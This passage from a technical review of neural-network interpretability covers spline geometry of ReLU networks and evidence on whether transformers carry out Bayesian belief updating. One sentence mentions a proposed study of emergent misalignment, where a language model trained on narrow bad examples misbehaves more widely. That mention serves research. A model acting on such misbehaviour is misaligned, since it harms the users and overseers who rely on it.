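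score = max{−1, x₂ − x₁ − 2, x₃ − x₂ − 2, x₄ − x₃ − 2}.

There are 13 regions if we count each combination of active units and pooling winner separately, but they share these four formulas. The table lists the formula for three traces.

| Trace | Active unit | Slope | Offset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3, 1) | second | (0, −1, 1, 0) | −2 | 1 |
| (0, 3, 1, 0) | first | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | −2 | 1 |
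| (0, 0, 0, 0) | none | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |

A slope can be misleading because it describes the network only within one region. The flat trace has a slope of zero, which suggests that no sample matters, but raising the second sample by 2.1 would produce a referral.

The steady climb (0, 2, 4, 6) lies where three regions meet. Adding 0.01 to its second sample gives the slope (−1, 1, 0, 0), and adding 0.01 to its fourth gives (0, 0, −1, 1). Both changed inputs lead to a referral with a score of 0.01, but their explanations have no samples in common.

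### The slope as a template

An image classifier has one slope for each class, with a weight for every pixel. Balestriero and Baraniuk interpret each slope as a template that the network compares with the image. On this view, a deep network is a set of matched filters whose patterns change from one image to the next. The slope is also the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which researchers had been plotting for years as a "saliency map". The map gives the exact slope of the region for a ReLU network, but only an approximation near the image for a network with smooth activation functions.

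The formula holds for any weights, so it does not pass the first test by itself. Balestriero and Baraniuk also derived what training should do to the templates. In an idealised network with a limit on the templates' size, the best template for the correct class is a scaled copy of the training image, and the best templates for the wrong classes are negative copies of it. When they compared a small and a large trained network on MNIST, the larger one's correct and incorrect templates were closer to opposites, as the theory predicts.

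In practice, the templates are hard to read. Balestriero and Baraniuk plotted them for a picture of an aeroplane and conceded that they "might seem rather incoherent on visual inspection". The plots also omit the offset, which can outweigh the template. One network trained with biases and batch normalisation classified 80.6% of CIFAR10 test pictures correctly with the full formula, but only 34.6% without the offset. Another network, trained without biases or batch normalisation, reached 76.0% from its templates alone, so the importance of the offset depends on how the network is trained.

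The template view also suggested a change to training. Matched filters are the best choice when the only disturbance is Gaussian noise, but photographs also vary in pose and lighting. Balestriero and Baraniuk therefore added a penalty that pushes the last layer's weights for different classes towards right angles with each other. This raised test accuracy on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 without changing the architecture.

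### How many regions there are

A layer with D ReLU units can have up to 2^D patterns of activity, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. The actual number is smaller, but still far too large for anyone to list a large network's formulas.

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, make the problem manageable by computing the regions exactly on a flat, two-dimensional slice of the input space, such as the plane through three images. Each first-layer unit switches on or off across a straight line in the slice, and these lines cut the slice into polygons. Within a polygon, the first layer is affine, so each second-layer unit also switches along a straight line there. The procedure repeats for every layer, and the last unit's line is the decision boundary. The table shows results for small fully connected and convolutional networks, using the same slice for both networks on each dataset.

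| Network | Dataset | Parameters | Regions in the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 44,860 | 318 |
| Convolutional | MNIST | 39,780 | 8,814 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 44,860 | 1,364 |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 39,780 | 28,222 |

The convolutional networks have fewer parameters but over 20 times as many regions, because each filter acts at many positions and adds a separate boundary line at each one. With more regions in the same slice, each formula covers a smaller area. For VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, SplineCam took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. In the VGG tests, Humayun and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling for simplicity, so the network they plotted differed slightly from the usual one.

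The plots can reveal faults. Humayun and colleagues generated images that lie exactly on a network's boundary between the digits 2 and 3, and some clearly looked like a 3. A good boundary would run through ambiguous images, so this one was probably in the wrong place.

A slice can also miss a nearby boundary. Suppose we plot the example network around the trace (0, 0, 3, 1), varying only the first and fourth samples. The third sample still exceeds the second by 3, so the entire plot shows referrals, even though the boundary is only 0.71 away in another direction. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices as future work.

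### Regions during training

The regions move as training changes the weights. Humayun and colleagues followed a network that learned to distinguish two breeds of cat. Its boundary hardly moved between passes 50 and 100 through the training data, changed suddenly between passes 100 and 150, and stayed nearly the same from pass 200 to the end. In one of the two slices they plotted, the sudden change moved the boundary out of view. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) links the movement of regions to grokking, in which a network begins to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

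Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that engineers often use in training, is also a theoretical reason to expect fewer regions than the upper limit. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, explain its effect on a network with one input and one hidden layer. Each ReLU unit, v·ReLU(wx − b), puts a kink in the graph, where the slope changes by |v||w|. Different weights can produce the same kink. For example, 4·ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(2x) are the same function, but half the sum of their squared weights is 8.5 for the first and 4 for the second. Weight decay favours the second, for which half the sum equals the change in slope.

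The penalty therefore adds up the changes in slope at all kinks. Parhi and Nowak show that at least one best solution has fewer kinks than there are data points, however many units the network has. Unlike the formula for the regions, this result concerns trained weights, but it assumes that training finds a best solution. The bound on kinks also covers only this simple type of network.

### Curvature Tuning

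If sharp corners between regions make a network fragile, rounding them might help. Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, replace every ReLU in a trained network with

f(z) = ½ z σ(βz/(1 − β)) + ½ (1 − β) ln(1 + e^(z/(1 − β))),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). As β approaches 1, f becomes the ReLU, and smaller values make the bend more gradual. The first half of f blurs the choice between the two affine pieces, and the second half blurs the maximum itself. The first tends to lower the unit's output and the second to raise it, so Hu and Balestriero average them to limit the shift.

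The shift doesn't vanish completely. In the example network, setting β to 0.5 lowers the activation from 2 to about 1.89, so a referral requires a jump of about 2.11 instead of 2.

The method only searches for a good value of β, so the network needs no retraining. When the networks moved to other image datasets, the paper reports relative improvements in accuracy of 2.57% for ResNet-18 and 1.74% for ResNet-50. Under adversarial attack, the relative improvements were 11.76% and 348.44%. A relative gain can be very large when the starting accuracy is low. For example, going from 2% to 9% would be a gain of 350%. Hu and Balestriero describe choosing β by its performance on the test set, which makes the gains look larger than they would be on fresh data.

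Curvature Tuning counts as a repair under the third test, although the evidence for the size of the repair is weak. Its theory also wrongly states that the network becomes linear at β = 0, where f is still curved. At −2, 0 and 2, f equals about −0.44, 0.35 and 1.56, and these points do not lie on a line. The error does not affect the experiments, which used only values of β from 0.5 upwards.

### Features for detecting toxic text

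Spline theory is exact for ReLU networks, but current language models use smooth activation functions. They also use attention, which multiplies activations by one another, and normalisation, which divides activations by a measure of their overall size. None of these is piecewise linear. Balestriero and Baraniuk point out that a spline can approximate a smooth network as closely as desired, though a closer approximation needs more pieces.

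An approximate description may be enough to build a detector. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, computed seven numbers per layer from the geometry of the feed-forward regions, or 224 for a model with 32 layers, and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise toxic text. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random toxic text gets a higher score than a random harmless one, was 99.18% with features from Llama2-7B and 98.45% with features from Mistral-7B. Guessing would give 50%, and six existing detectors scored between 65.20% and 82.08% on the same test set. With features from only the first three layers and a different classifier, the AUC was still 94.68% for Llama2-7B and 93.73% for Mistral-7B.

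As with the nuisance variables in image classifiers, finding information about toxicity doesn't show that the model uses it. A classifier trained on 224 ordinary activations would be a useful comparison, because those might work just as well.

### One linear map for one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, writes a language model's output for a single prompt as a linear map. The method runs the model once and freezes three things at the values they took: the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation steps and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. Many open models have no biases, so what remains is purely linear:

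y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_kx_k.

Here y is the list of numbers the model uses to predict the next word, each x is the list representing one piece of the prompt, and each J is a table of weights. Golden tested models from several families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. At standard numerical precision, the sum reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million.

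For the activation function Swish(z) = z·σ(z), freezing the factor σ(z) at z = 2 gives the linear function 0.88z, since σ(2) is about 0.88. This function has the correct value at 2, about 1.76, but its slope is 0.88, while the slope of Swish there is about 1.09. The frozen version therefore underestimates the effect of a small change in z.

In a ReLU network, one slope both reproduces the output and predicts how it responds to small changes in the input. In a language model, these two tasks require different tables. Golden's tables reproduce the output, and the ordinary derivative predicts the response to small changes. Golden states that the model is not piecewise linear and that the tables would be extremely different for a nearby input. He adds that this may matter less for language, since prompts consist of words from a fixed vocabulary and inputs between those words never occur. But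 a doctor who asks what the model would have recommended without one of the symptoms still needs a new set of tables.

Reproducing one output is also a weak requirement. If the input is (1, 2) and the output is 5, the weights (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2) all reproduce it, but they attribute it to the two inputs differently. Golden's tables deserve more attention than arbitrary weights because they come from the model's own weights, but the tiny error doesn't show that they are the right explanation.

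The contents of the tables are more informative. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden broke each table down into pairs of input and output patterns and ranked them by strength. A few pairs dominated, and many of the strongest corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". The patterns in the early layers were unintelligible.

Golden also computed a table from the phrase "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer and blended its effect into the model's processing of other prompts. Gemma 3 then completed a sentence about visiting New York with a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden reports this as a pilot with one example from each of three models, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works.

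### Regions as the parts to study

Explaining a network requires choosing which parts to explain. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue that groups of neighbouring regions are better candidates than units or directions (fixed weighted combinations of units).

Black and colleagues object to explaining a network through its units because many units respond to unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions avoid some of this confusion, but a direction's meaning can depend on the size of the activations. In a purely linear network without biases, doubling a layer's activations would double every later activation and leave the prediction unchanged. In a network with ReLUs, doubling them can switch later units on or off. When Black and colleagues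 scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the prediction changed to cheetah. A theory of directions therefore has to include the range of sizes over which a direction keeps its meaning.

Region boundaries might supply that range. The network applies the same affine formula to every input in a region, and neighbouring regions usually differ only in whether a single unit is active, so their formulas should be similar. Black and colleagues label each region with a spline code, a list with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one, so the example trace has the code 010.

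They tested three predictions. The first was that regions have a single meaning even where units don't. They grouped activations from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-small by similarity, and most groups had one clear subject, such as an animal, DNA sequences or an emotional state. Grouping by spline codes also brought together inputs with similar meanings. But directions found by a standard statistical method were also largely consistent in meaning, which weakens the case for replacing them.

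The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues counted the units that switched between two images and divided by the distance between the images' activations. The prediction held in the trained network but not in an untrained one. The difference was small, though it grew in later layers.

The third prediction, that the label changes where region boundaries are dense, was only partly right. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to zero when they scaled activations down, but when they scaled activations up, labels changed in places with few boundaries.

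In the example network, the recommendation doesn't always change where the input crosses from one region to another. If we shrink the trace (0, 0, 3, 1) to two thirds of its size, the jump falls to 2 and the referral disappears, but no unit switches, so the code is still 010. The unit switches off at one third of the original size, when the recommendation has already changed.

Black and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units, and a direction that is meaningful in one region may not be in another. Assigning each activation to one group also treats it as a single feature, but a useful explanation would break it into several features that people can understand separately. If networks mostly represent features as directions that work everywhere, the extra complexity brings little benefit.

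They reply that even a complete list of directions would not tell us which units switch on when several features occur together. They suggest combining the approaches by looking for a dictionary of patterns in the spline codes, but they are unsure whether studying regions is worth the effort. They also leave open how to define regions in transformers, where smooth activation functions blur the boundaries and attention multiplies activations from different positions together.

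The underlying theory is still used. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reviews it in an appendix as a way to analyse how networks work internally.

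## Transformers trained on data from a known graphical model

Spline theory attaches no meaning to any single activation, but to support a graphical-model account, researchers have to show that certain activations hold the posterior of a particular latent variable. They can't check this with ordinary text, because the latent variables behind it and their exact posteriors are unknown. Several groups have therefore generated data from a small graphical model of their own and trained an ordinary transformer to predict the data, usually without showing it the latent variables. They can then compute the exact posteriors and look for them in the transformer's outputs and activations.

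### Beliefs about a hidden state

Many of these experiments use a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state can change at random at each step and emits a visible symbol. Suppose a patient's heart is in state A or state B, and a monitor shows a 1 or a 0 every minute. The state stays the same from one minute to the next with probability 0.9. The monitor shows a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B.

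At the start, both states are equally likely. After a 1, the posterior for state A is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 0.727. The state may then change, which lowers the probability to 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1, or 0.682. A second 1 raises it to 0.851. Researchers call this running posterior a belief, a technical term that doesn't imply a mind.

| Moment | Belief in state A | Probability that the next symbol is a 1 |
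|---|---|---|
| Before the first symbol | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| After a 1 | 0.727 | |
| After the transition | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| After a second 1 | 0.851 | |
| After the transition | 0.781 | 0.690 |

The same calculation works for any number of states. Let η be the list of current beliefs, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table that gives, for every pair of states, the probability of moving from one to the other and emitting the symbol x. After the symbol x, the new beliefs are

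η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

Training pushes a transformer's output towards the last column of the table above. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the symbol that came next. After a single 1, the average loss is lowest when the network gives another 1 a probability of 0.641. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, point out that this is true of any architecture. The loss determines the ideal output, but not whether a given network can learn it, or how.

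A transformer that outputs 0.641 after a 1 and 0.690 after two 1s matches the exact predictions, but it could have memorised them. If a simple formula also recovers the beliefs 0.727 and 0.851 from its residual stream, the posterior is decodable. The posterior may still play no part in the output, just as pose and lighting may be decodable from an image classifier without affecting its output.

Testing whether the network uses the belief requires changing it. After two 1s, for example, an experimenter could shift the activations until the formula gives 0.380, the belief after a 1 and a 0. If the network computes its output from this belief, its predicted probability of another 1 should fall from 0.690 to 0.502.

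### Outputs that match the exact predictions

Agarwal and colleagues ruled out memorisation by using a new hidden Markov model for every training sequence. Each model had five states and five symbols, and the prompt included its probabilities, so the network had to learn only the updating procedure. Their transformer had nine layers and 2.68 million parameters.

They compared the entropy of its output with the entropy of the exact posterior. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely outcomes and 0 for a certain outcome. At the training length of 20 symbols, the average difference was 0.000075 bits. It grew to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50.

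In another task, the prompt revealed a one-to-one code between 20 symbols, one pair at a time. The exact posterior for the next pair is uniform over the outputs that have not yet appeared, so its entropy falls from 4.32 bits with 20 outputs left to 1 bit with two. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes, too many to memorise. A six-layer transformer came within 0.003 bits of the exact entropy on average.

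Based on these results, Agarwal and colleagues claim agreement to between 0.001 and 0.0001 bits, but their comparison of four architectures gives larger errors. The last column shows accuracy on a memory task, in which the model is given a cue and must recall the symbol that appeared with it earlier.

| Network | Secret code, error in bits | Hidden Markov models, error in bits | Memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
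| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Fully connected | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

Mamba and the older LSTM read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size. The table shows that training does not guarantee good agreement, since the LSTM and the fully connected network trained on the same hidden Markov models and failed. Good agreement also does not require attention, because Mamba did better than the transformer on those models.

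The transformer's error of 0.049 bits is about 650 times the earlier figure of 0.000075, and the companion paper *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) also gives 0.049. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the larger error to the use of a smaller transformer in the comparison, but the two sizes they report, 2.7 million and 2.68 million parameters, are too close to explain it.

Entropy is also an incomplete measure, because the probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) have the same entropy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions on the hidden Markov task. They report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 and an average total variation distance (the largest disagreement about the probability of any event) of 0.018. These averages cannot both be right, because Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to the square root of half the divergence, which is about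 0.007. Either figure would still mean close agreement.

The paper also describes the training target as both the next symbol and the hidden state. If the target was the hidden state, the network was given that state during training, so the match is weaker evidence about what a network can learn from prediction alone.

### Mistakes shared with belief propagation

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) used a tree instead of a chain. A root symbol, one of four, produces two children, each child produces two more, and after four generations there are 16 leaves, which form the transformer's input sequence. Each pair of children can come from only one parent symbol, so someone who knows the rules and all the leaves can work out the whole tree with certainty.

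The researchers then made the problem ambiguous by removing some of the structure, a procedure they call hierarchical filtering (unrelated to the filters of a convolutional network). At filtering level 2, for example, the four symbols in the second generation each depend on the root but no longer on one another. Strong correlations remain only within blocks of four neighbouring leaves.

Their transformer had four layers with one attention head each. They trained it to predict the symbol at either the root or one masked leaf, and belief propagation solves both problems exactly. With enough data, the transformer matched belief propagation's accuracy. Its predicted probabilities were also close to the exact ones, although its training targets were only the correct symbols.

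Garnier-Brun and colleagues also trained networks at one filtering level and tested them at another. Belief propagation loses a predictable amount of accuracy when it assumes the wrong level, and the networks' accuracy fell to match. This is better evidence than a match on familiar data, where any good strategy would give similar answers. On completely random sequences, the networks' masked-leaf predictions still correlated strongly with those of belief propagation, but with more scatter.

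Early in training, the networks' outputs were closest to those of belief propagation with most of the tree's structure removed. They then moved step by step towards the outputs of versions that included more of the tree's levels, so the networks learned relations between nearby leaves before relations between distant ones.

These trees all have the same shape, unlike the parse trees of real sentences. Garnier-Brun and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers sometimes failed to match the best algorithm on highly ambiguous grammars.

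### Posteriors in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for beliefs in the activations. Their main data source, Mess3, resembles the heart example but has three states and three symbols. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its most likely symbol with probability 0.85. The beliefs in the three states add up to 1, so every combination is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

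The transformer had four layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues recorded the stream for all possible inputs of up to ten symbols. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came closest to the exact beliefs. These sums reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the remaining 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs collapsed the pattern to a point, so the regression could not have produced the fractal by itself. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

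In this experiment, however, the beliefs and the next-symbol probabilities contain the same information. The same is true in the heart example, where the probability of a 1 is 0.3 plus half the belief after the transition, so a network that outputs the right probability must encode the belief in some form.

In a second data source, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol prediction. The source repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. After seeing the first bit, an observer who knows the position in the cycle predicts that the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But the observer must remember the first bit because it helps determine the third. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the decoded beliefs agreed closely with the distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1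 is perfect agreement) and much less closely with the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

For these data, the regression recovered the beliefs only when it used the activations of all layers together, which also gave it several times as many coefficients to fit. Shai and colleagues suggest that the final layer can drop distinctions that the next prediction doesn't need. They also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require the linear representation that training produced.

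Garnier-Brun and colleagues used probes, small networks that try to recover a leaf's ancestors from its activations in the transformer. The probes could recover the parent after the first layer, the grandparent as well after the second, and so on, with lower accuracy for more distant ancestors. Because the probes were nonlinear, they could have worked out some of the answer themselves. But identical probes did much worse on earlier layers, so the later layers must have contributed to the answer. In these data the leaves determine the ancestors, so the probes tested whether the activations encode the values of latent variables, not graded probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues decoded even less from their transformers, only the entropy of the posterior.

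This order suggests each layer climbs one level of the tree, as belief propagation does. Garnier-Brun and colleagues worked out by hand how a four-layer transformer can carry out exact belief propagation using 28 numbers per position, fewer than the 128 in their trained networks. They don't claim the trained networks work this way. Their three-layer networks also reached the best accuracy at naming the root, so the task does not require one layer per level.

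### How attention changes the update

Each exact update starts from the result of the previous one, but an attention layer adds up contributions from all earlier symbols at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what Bayesian updating becomes under this restriction. Their constrained update starts from the long-run probabilities π of the states and adds a separate correction for each symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence:

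constrained belief = π + Σₛ [P(current state | symbol s) − π].

In the heart example, π is 0.5 for each state, and a 1 in the current minute adds 0.227 to the belief in state A. Each transition multiplies the belief's difference from 0.5 by 0.8, so a 1 from n minutes ago adds 0.8ⁿ × 0.227.

| Number of 1s in a row | Exact belief in state A | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
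| 2 | 0.851 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 0.905 | 1.055 |

The constrained update counts overlapping evidence in full. After three 1s the result is no longer a probability, so something after the attention layer has to correct it.

Piotrowski and colleagues tested the theory on single-layer transformers, again with Mess3 data. If the state moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the attention to a symbol n places back should be proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x = 0.15, the attention should shrink to 0.55 times its value with each step back. The trained attention weights followed this curve and hardly depended on which symbols were in the sequence. After the attention step, the activations formed the fractal that the constrained update predicts, and after the feed-forward step they formed the fractal of the exact beliefs.

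The theory also predicted the directions and relative lengths of the attention layer's value vectors. It predicted the wrong sign for the numbers that represent the first two symbols of a sequence, and Piotrowski and colleagues cannot explain why. The match after the attention step was close when a state emitted its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsened outside that range.

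Their most useful prediction concerns states that change often. If the heart switched states with probability 0.9 every minute, a 1 from the previous minute would be evidence for state B now, and the factor of 0.8 would become −0.8. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't add a symbol's contribution at one distance and subtract it at the next. For Mess3, the factor is negative when x is above 1/3. In that range, one-head transformers predicted less well and formed a distorted version of the beliefs. With a second head, the network learned the predicted solution, in which one head handles symbols an even number of places back and the other handles symbols an odd number of places back.

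This satisfies the second of the four tests because the theory predicted something new about trained networks. Adding the head also counts as a repair under the third test, though only for a one-layer network.

### Whether the network uses its beliefs

None of the four papers reports changing a decoded belief and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Shai and colleagues state that they did not directly test whether their transformer uses the beliefs for Bayesian updating. Garnier-Brun and colleagues rely on outputs, attention patterns and probes.

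Piotrowski and colleagues come closer, because they traced how the learned weights build the constrained belief and changed the number of heads. But a second head gives a network more capacity for any computation, so the evidence that it repairs this particular one is the oscillating pattern, which appeared as the theory predicted.

Agarwal and colleagues removed parts of trained networks. In the secret-code task, removing any layer raised the error more than tenfold, and removing one head in the first layer had a uniquely large effect. They also trained a transformer without attention in its top two layers on the hidden Markov task. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, but 0.56 bits at 30 and 1.79 bits at 50. For comparison, complete uncertainty about five outcomes is 2.32 bits. These experiments show that the output depends on certain parts, but not that those parts hold a posterior,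 since removing a layer would damage almost any computation.

### Recovering the prior a transformer has learned

The posteriors in these experiments depend on a prior, and a trained network may not follow the prior that generated its data. Suppose all training sequences come from eight biased coins. The best predictor treats these eight biases as the only possibilities, which researchers call memorising. A generalising predictor allows for every possible bias. Earlier studies found that transformers shift from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks (here, coins) grows, even though memorising would still give the lowest training loss. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) summarises these studies as evidence that the diversity of tasks determines which prior the network follows.

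A single prediction isn't enough to identify the prior. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half on the first toss, and so does someone who is certain that the coin always lands the same way but doesn't know which. Long imagined sequences of tosses would distinguish the two, because the first person's would be about half heads and the second person's would be all heads or all tails.

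Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, apply this idea to transformers with a method called predictive Monte Carlo. They let a trained transformer continue a prompt many times and compute the share of 1s in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares approximates the posterior implied by the network's predictions. With an empty prompt, it approximates the prior. In one test, the transformer had trained on coins of every possible bias, and the prompt had 5 ones and 27 zeros. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.18, and the recovered posterior closely matched its shape. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it doesn't require locating the posterior in the activations.

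Aswadi and colleagues repeated this with draws from urns, linear regression and sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. In all three, the recovered posteriors moved from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks increased. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network first generalised and then shifted to memorising as training continued, so its prior could depend on when training stopped.

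The result was unclear for linear regression with eight training tasks and prompts unlike the training data, because the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising one. Either the network follows neither posterior, or the method doesn't apply to it. For these tasks, the method requires that the order of examples eventually stops affecting the network's own continuations, which Aswadi and colleagues could not verify.

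Other evidence on unfamiliar data is mixed. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites research in which capable transformers tracked exact Bayesian predictions on the types of task they had trained on but departed from them on other types. It warns that good average loss alone does not establish Bayesian behaviour. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers often gave results close to those of standard methods of Bayesian computation, even when the test data differed from the training data.

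Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether predictive Monte Carlo works on large language models. They propose a controlled study of emergent misalignment, where a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves more widely. Researchers could train a small transformer on text from a mixture of personas, then use the method to track the probability of each persona before and after the bad examples.

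### A test for large language models

A large language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, and many researchers have suggested that it does so by approximate Bayesian inference. Nobody knows the model's prior, so its predictions can't be compared with an exact posterior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) instead tests a property that Bayesian predictions must have under any prior if the order of the data doesn't matter.

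Suppose a trial of a headache drug has results for 50 of its 100 patients. Given these results alone, the probability of recovery should be the same for patient 51 as for patient 100. Imagining the results of the patients in between should therefore not change the prediction for patient 100 on average, which is called the martingale property.

For example, if 5 of 8 patients have recovered and every recovery rate was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the next patient a recovery probability of (5 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.6. Adding an imagined recovery to the data raises the probability for the following patient to 7/11, and adding an imagined failure lowers it to 6/11. The weighted average, 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11, is still 0.6. A predictor that gives the latest result too much weight might move to 0.7 or 0.5 instead. Its average would be 0.62, so its predictions would drift merely because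 its own guesses were added to the data.

Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three simple artificial data sources. The property held over short continuations, but in some settings the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian, and caution against using language models to fill in missing patients.

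The warning about patients is sound, because the order of patients in a trial is irrelevant. But the general conclusion is too broad. The results rule out only Bayesian updating that treats the examples as interchangeable. An exact Bayesian observer of the heart monitor also violates the martingale property, because it correctly takes the order of the symbols into account. After a single 1, the probability of a 1 is 0.641 for the next minute but 0.623 for the minute after. A language model that had learned from text to treat order as informative could likewise fail the test and still follow Bayes' rule. The models tested are also several generations old, and newer ones might behave differently.

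### TabPFN

TabPFN, a transformer from this line of research, already makes predictions on real tables, such as a list of patients with their test results and diagnoses. Its designers trained it on synthetic tables generated from random causal graphs, in which each column is a noisy function of the columns that cause it. A hospital can supply a table of past patients and a new patient's row, and TabPFN predicts the missing diagnosis without further training. Aswadi and colleagues call it the current state of the art for small tables. The Bayesian account of its training therefore passes the fourth test.

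TabPFN is trained to approximate the Bayesian prediction under the prior that generated its synthetic tables. This gives it a clearer probabilistic interpretation than a language model has, but doesn't show what its activations represent. The network may not need a posterior over causal graphs. If relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian, a table in which column A causes column B can have exactly the same statistics as one in which B causes A. Both graphs then give the same predictions for new rows, so distinguishing them would not reduce the training loss. Accurate TabPFN predictions of a disease are therefore not evidence about what causes it.

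Researchers have tried to check whether TabPFN's outputs satisfy a weaker version of the martingale property. According to Aswadi and colleagues, these tests need so many samples that the results are still inconclusive. Even a clear pass would apply only to the outputs. The method of Shai and colleagues could test the activations on synthetic tables, because the designers know the graph behind each one, but the graph behind a hospital's own table is unknown.

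## The claim that every transformer is a Bayesian network

The experiments in the last section measured whether particular trained transformers follow Bayes' rule, and the results depended on the task. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) claims that every transformer with sigmoid activation functions performs belief propagation, whatever its weights, so the claim would not need such measurements.

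### Adding log-odds

The argument starts from a rule for combining evidence that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed at Bletchley Park while breaking the Enigma cipher. The log-odds of a probability p are

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. Starting from even odds, the log-odds of independent pieces of evidence add. Suppose one test alone would raise the probability of a heart condition from 0.5 to 0.8, and an independent test alone would raise it to 0.7. The log-odds are 1.386 and 0.847. They add up to about 2.23, which corresponds to a probability of 0.903. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and changes nothing, while 0.8 and 0.2 cancel out.

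The same rule completes the belief propagation in the first section's heart example, where the message from the rise to the condition was (0.74, 0.26) and one patient in ten had the condition. The log-odds of 0.74 and 0.1 are 1.05 and −2.20. They add up to −1.15, which gives the posterior of 0.24.

Coppola writes the update of a belief from two neighbours' beliefs, m₀ and m₁, as

σ(w₀ logit(m₀) + w₁ logit(m₁) + b).

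With both weights equal to 1 and a bias of 0, this is Turing and Good's rule.

### Coppola's theorems

The general theorem applies to a transformer with any weights. Coppola constructs an implicit graph with one node for each token. The attention weights define the links, and the feed-forward weights determine how much each neighbour's belief counts. Attention gathers the neighbours' beliefs and the feed-forward layer combines them, so each layer is one round of "weighted" belief propagation.

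The construction theorem describes a transformer whose weights are chosen by hand so that it performs exact belief propagation on a graph specified in advance. Each layer has two attention heads, each of which fetches the belief of one neighbour. If a node depends on k others, intermediate nodes combine those k nodes in pairs, which multiplies the number of layers by log₂ k, rounded up. Since belief propagation is exact on trees, this transformer gives exact posteriors on any tree after enough rounds for messages to cross it.

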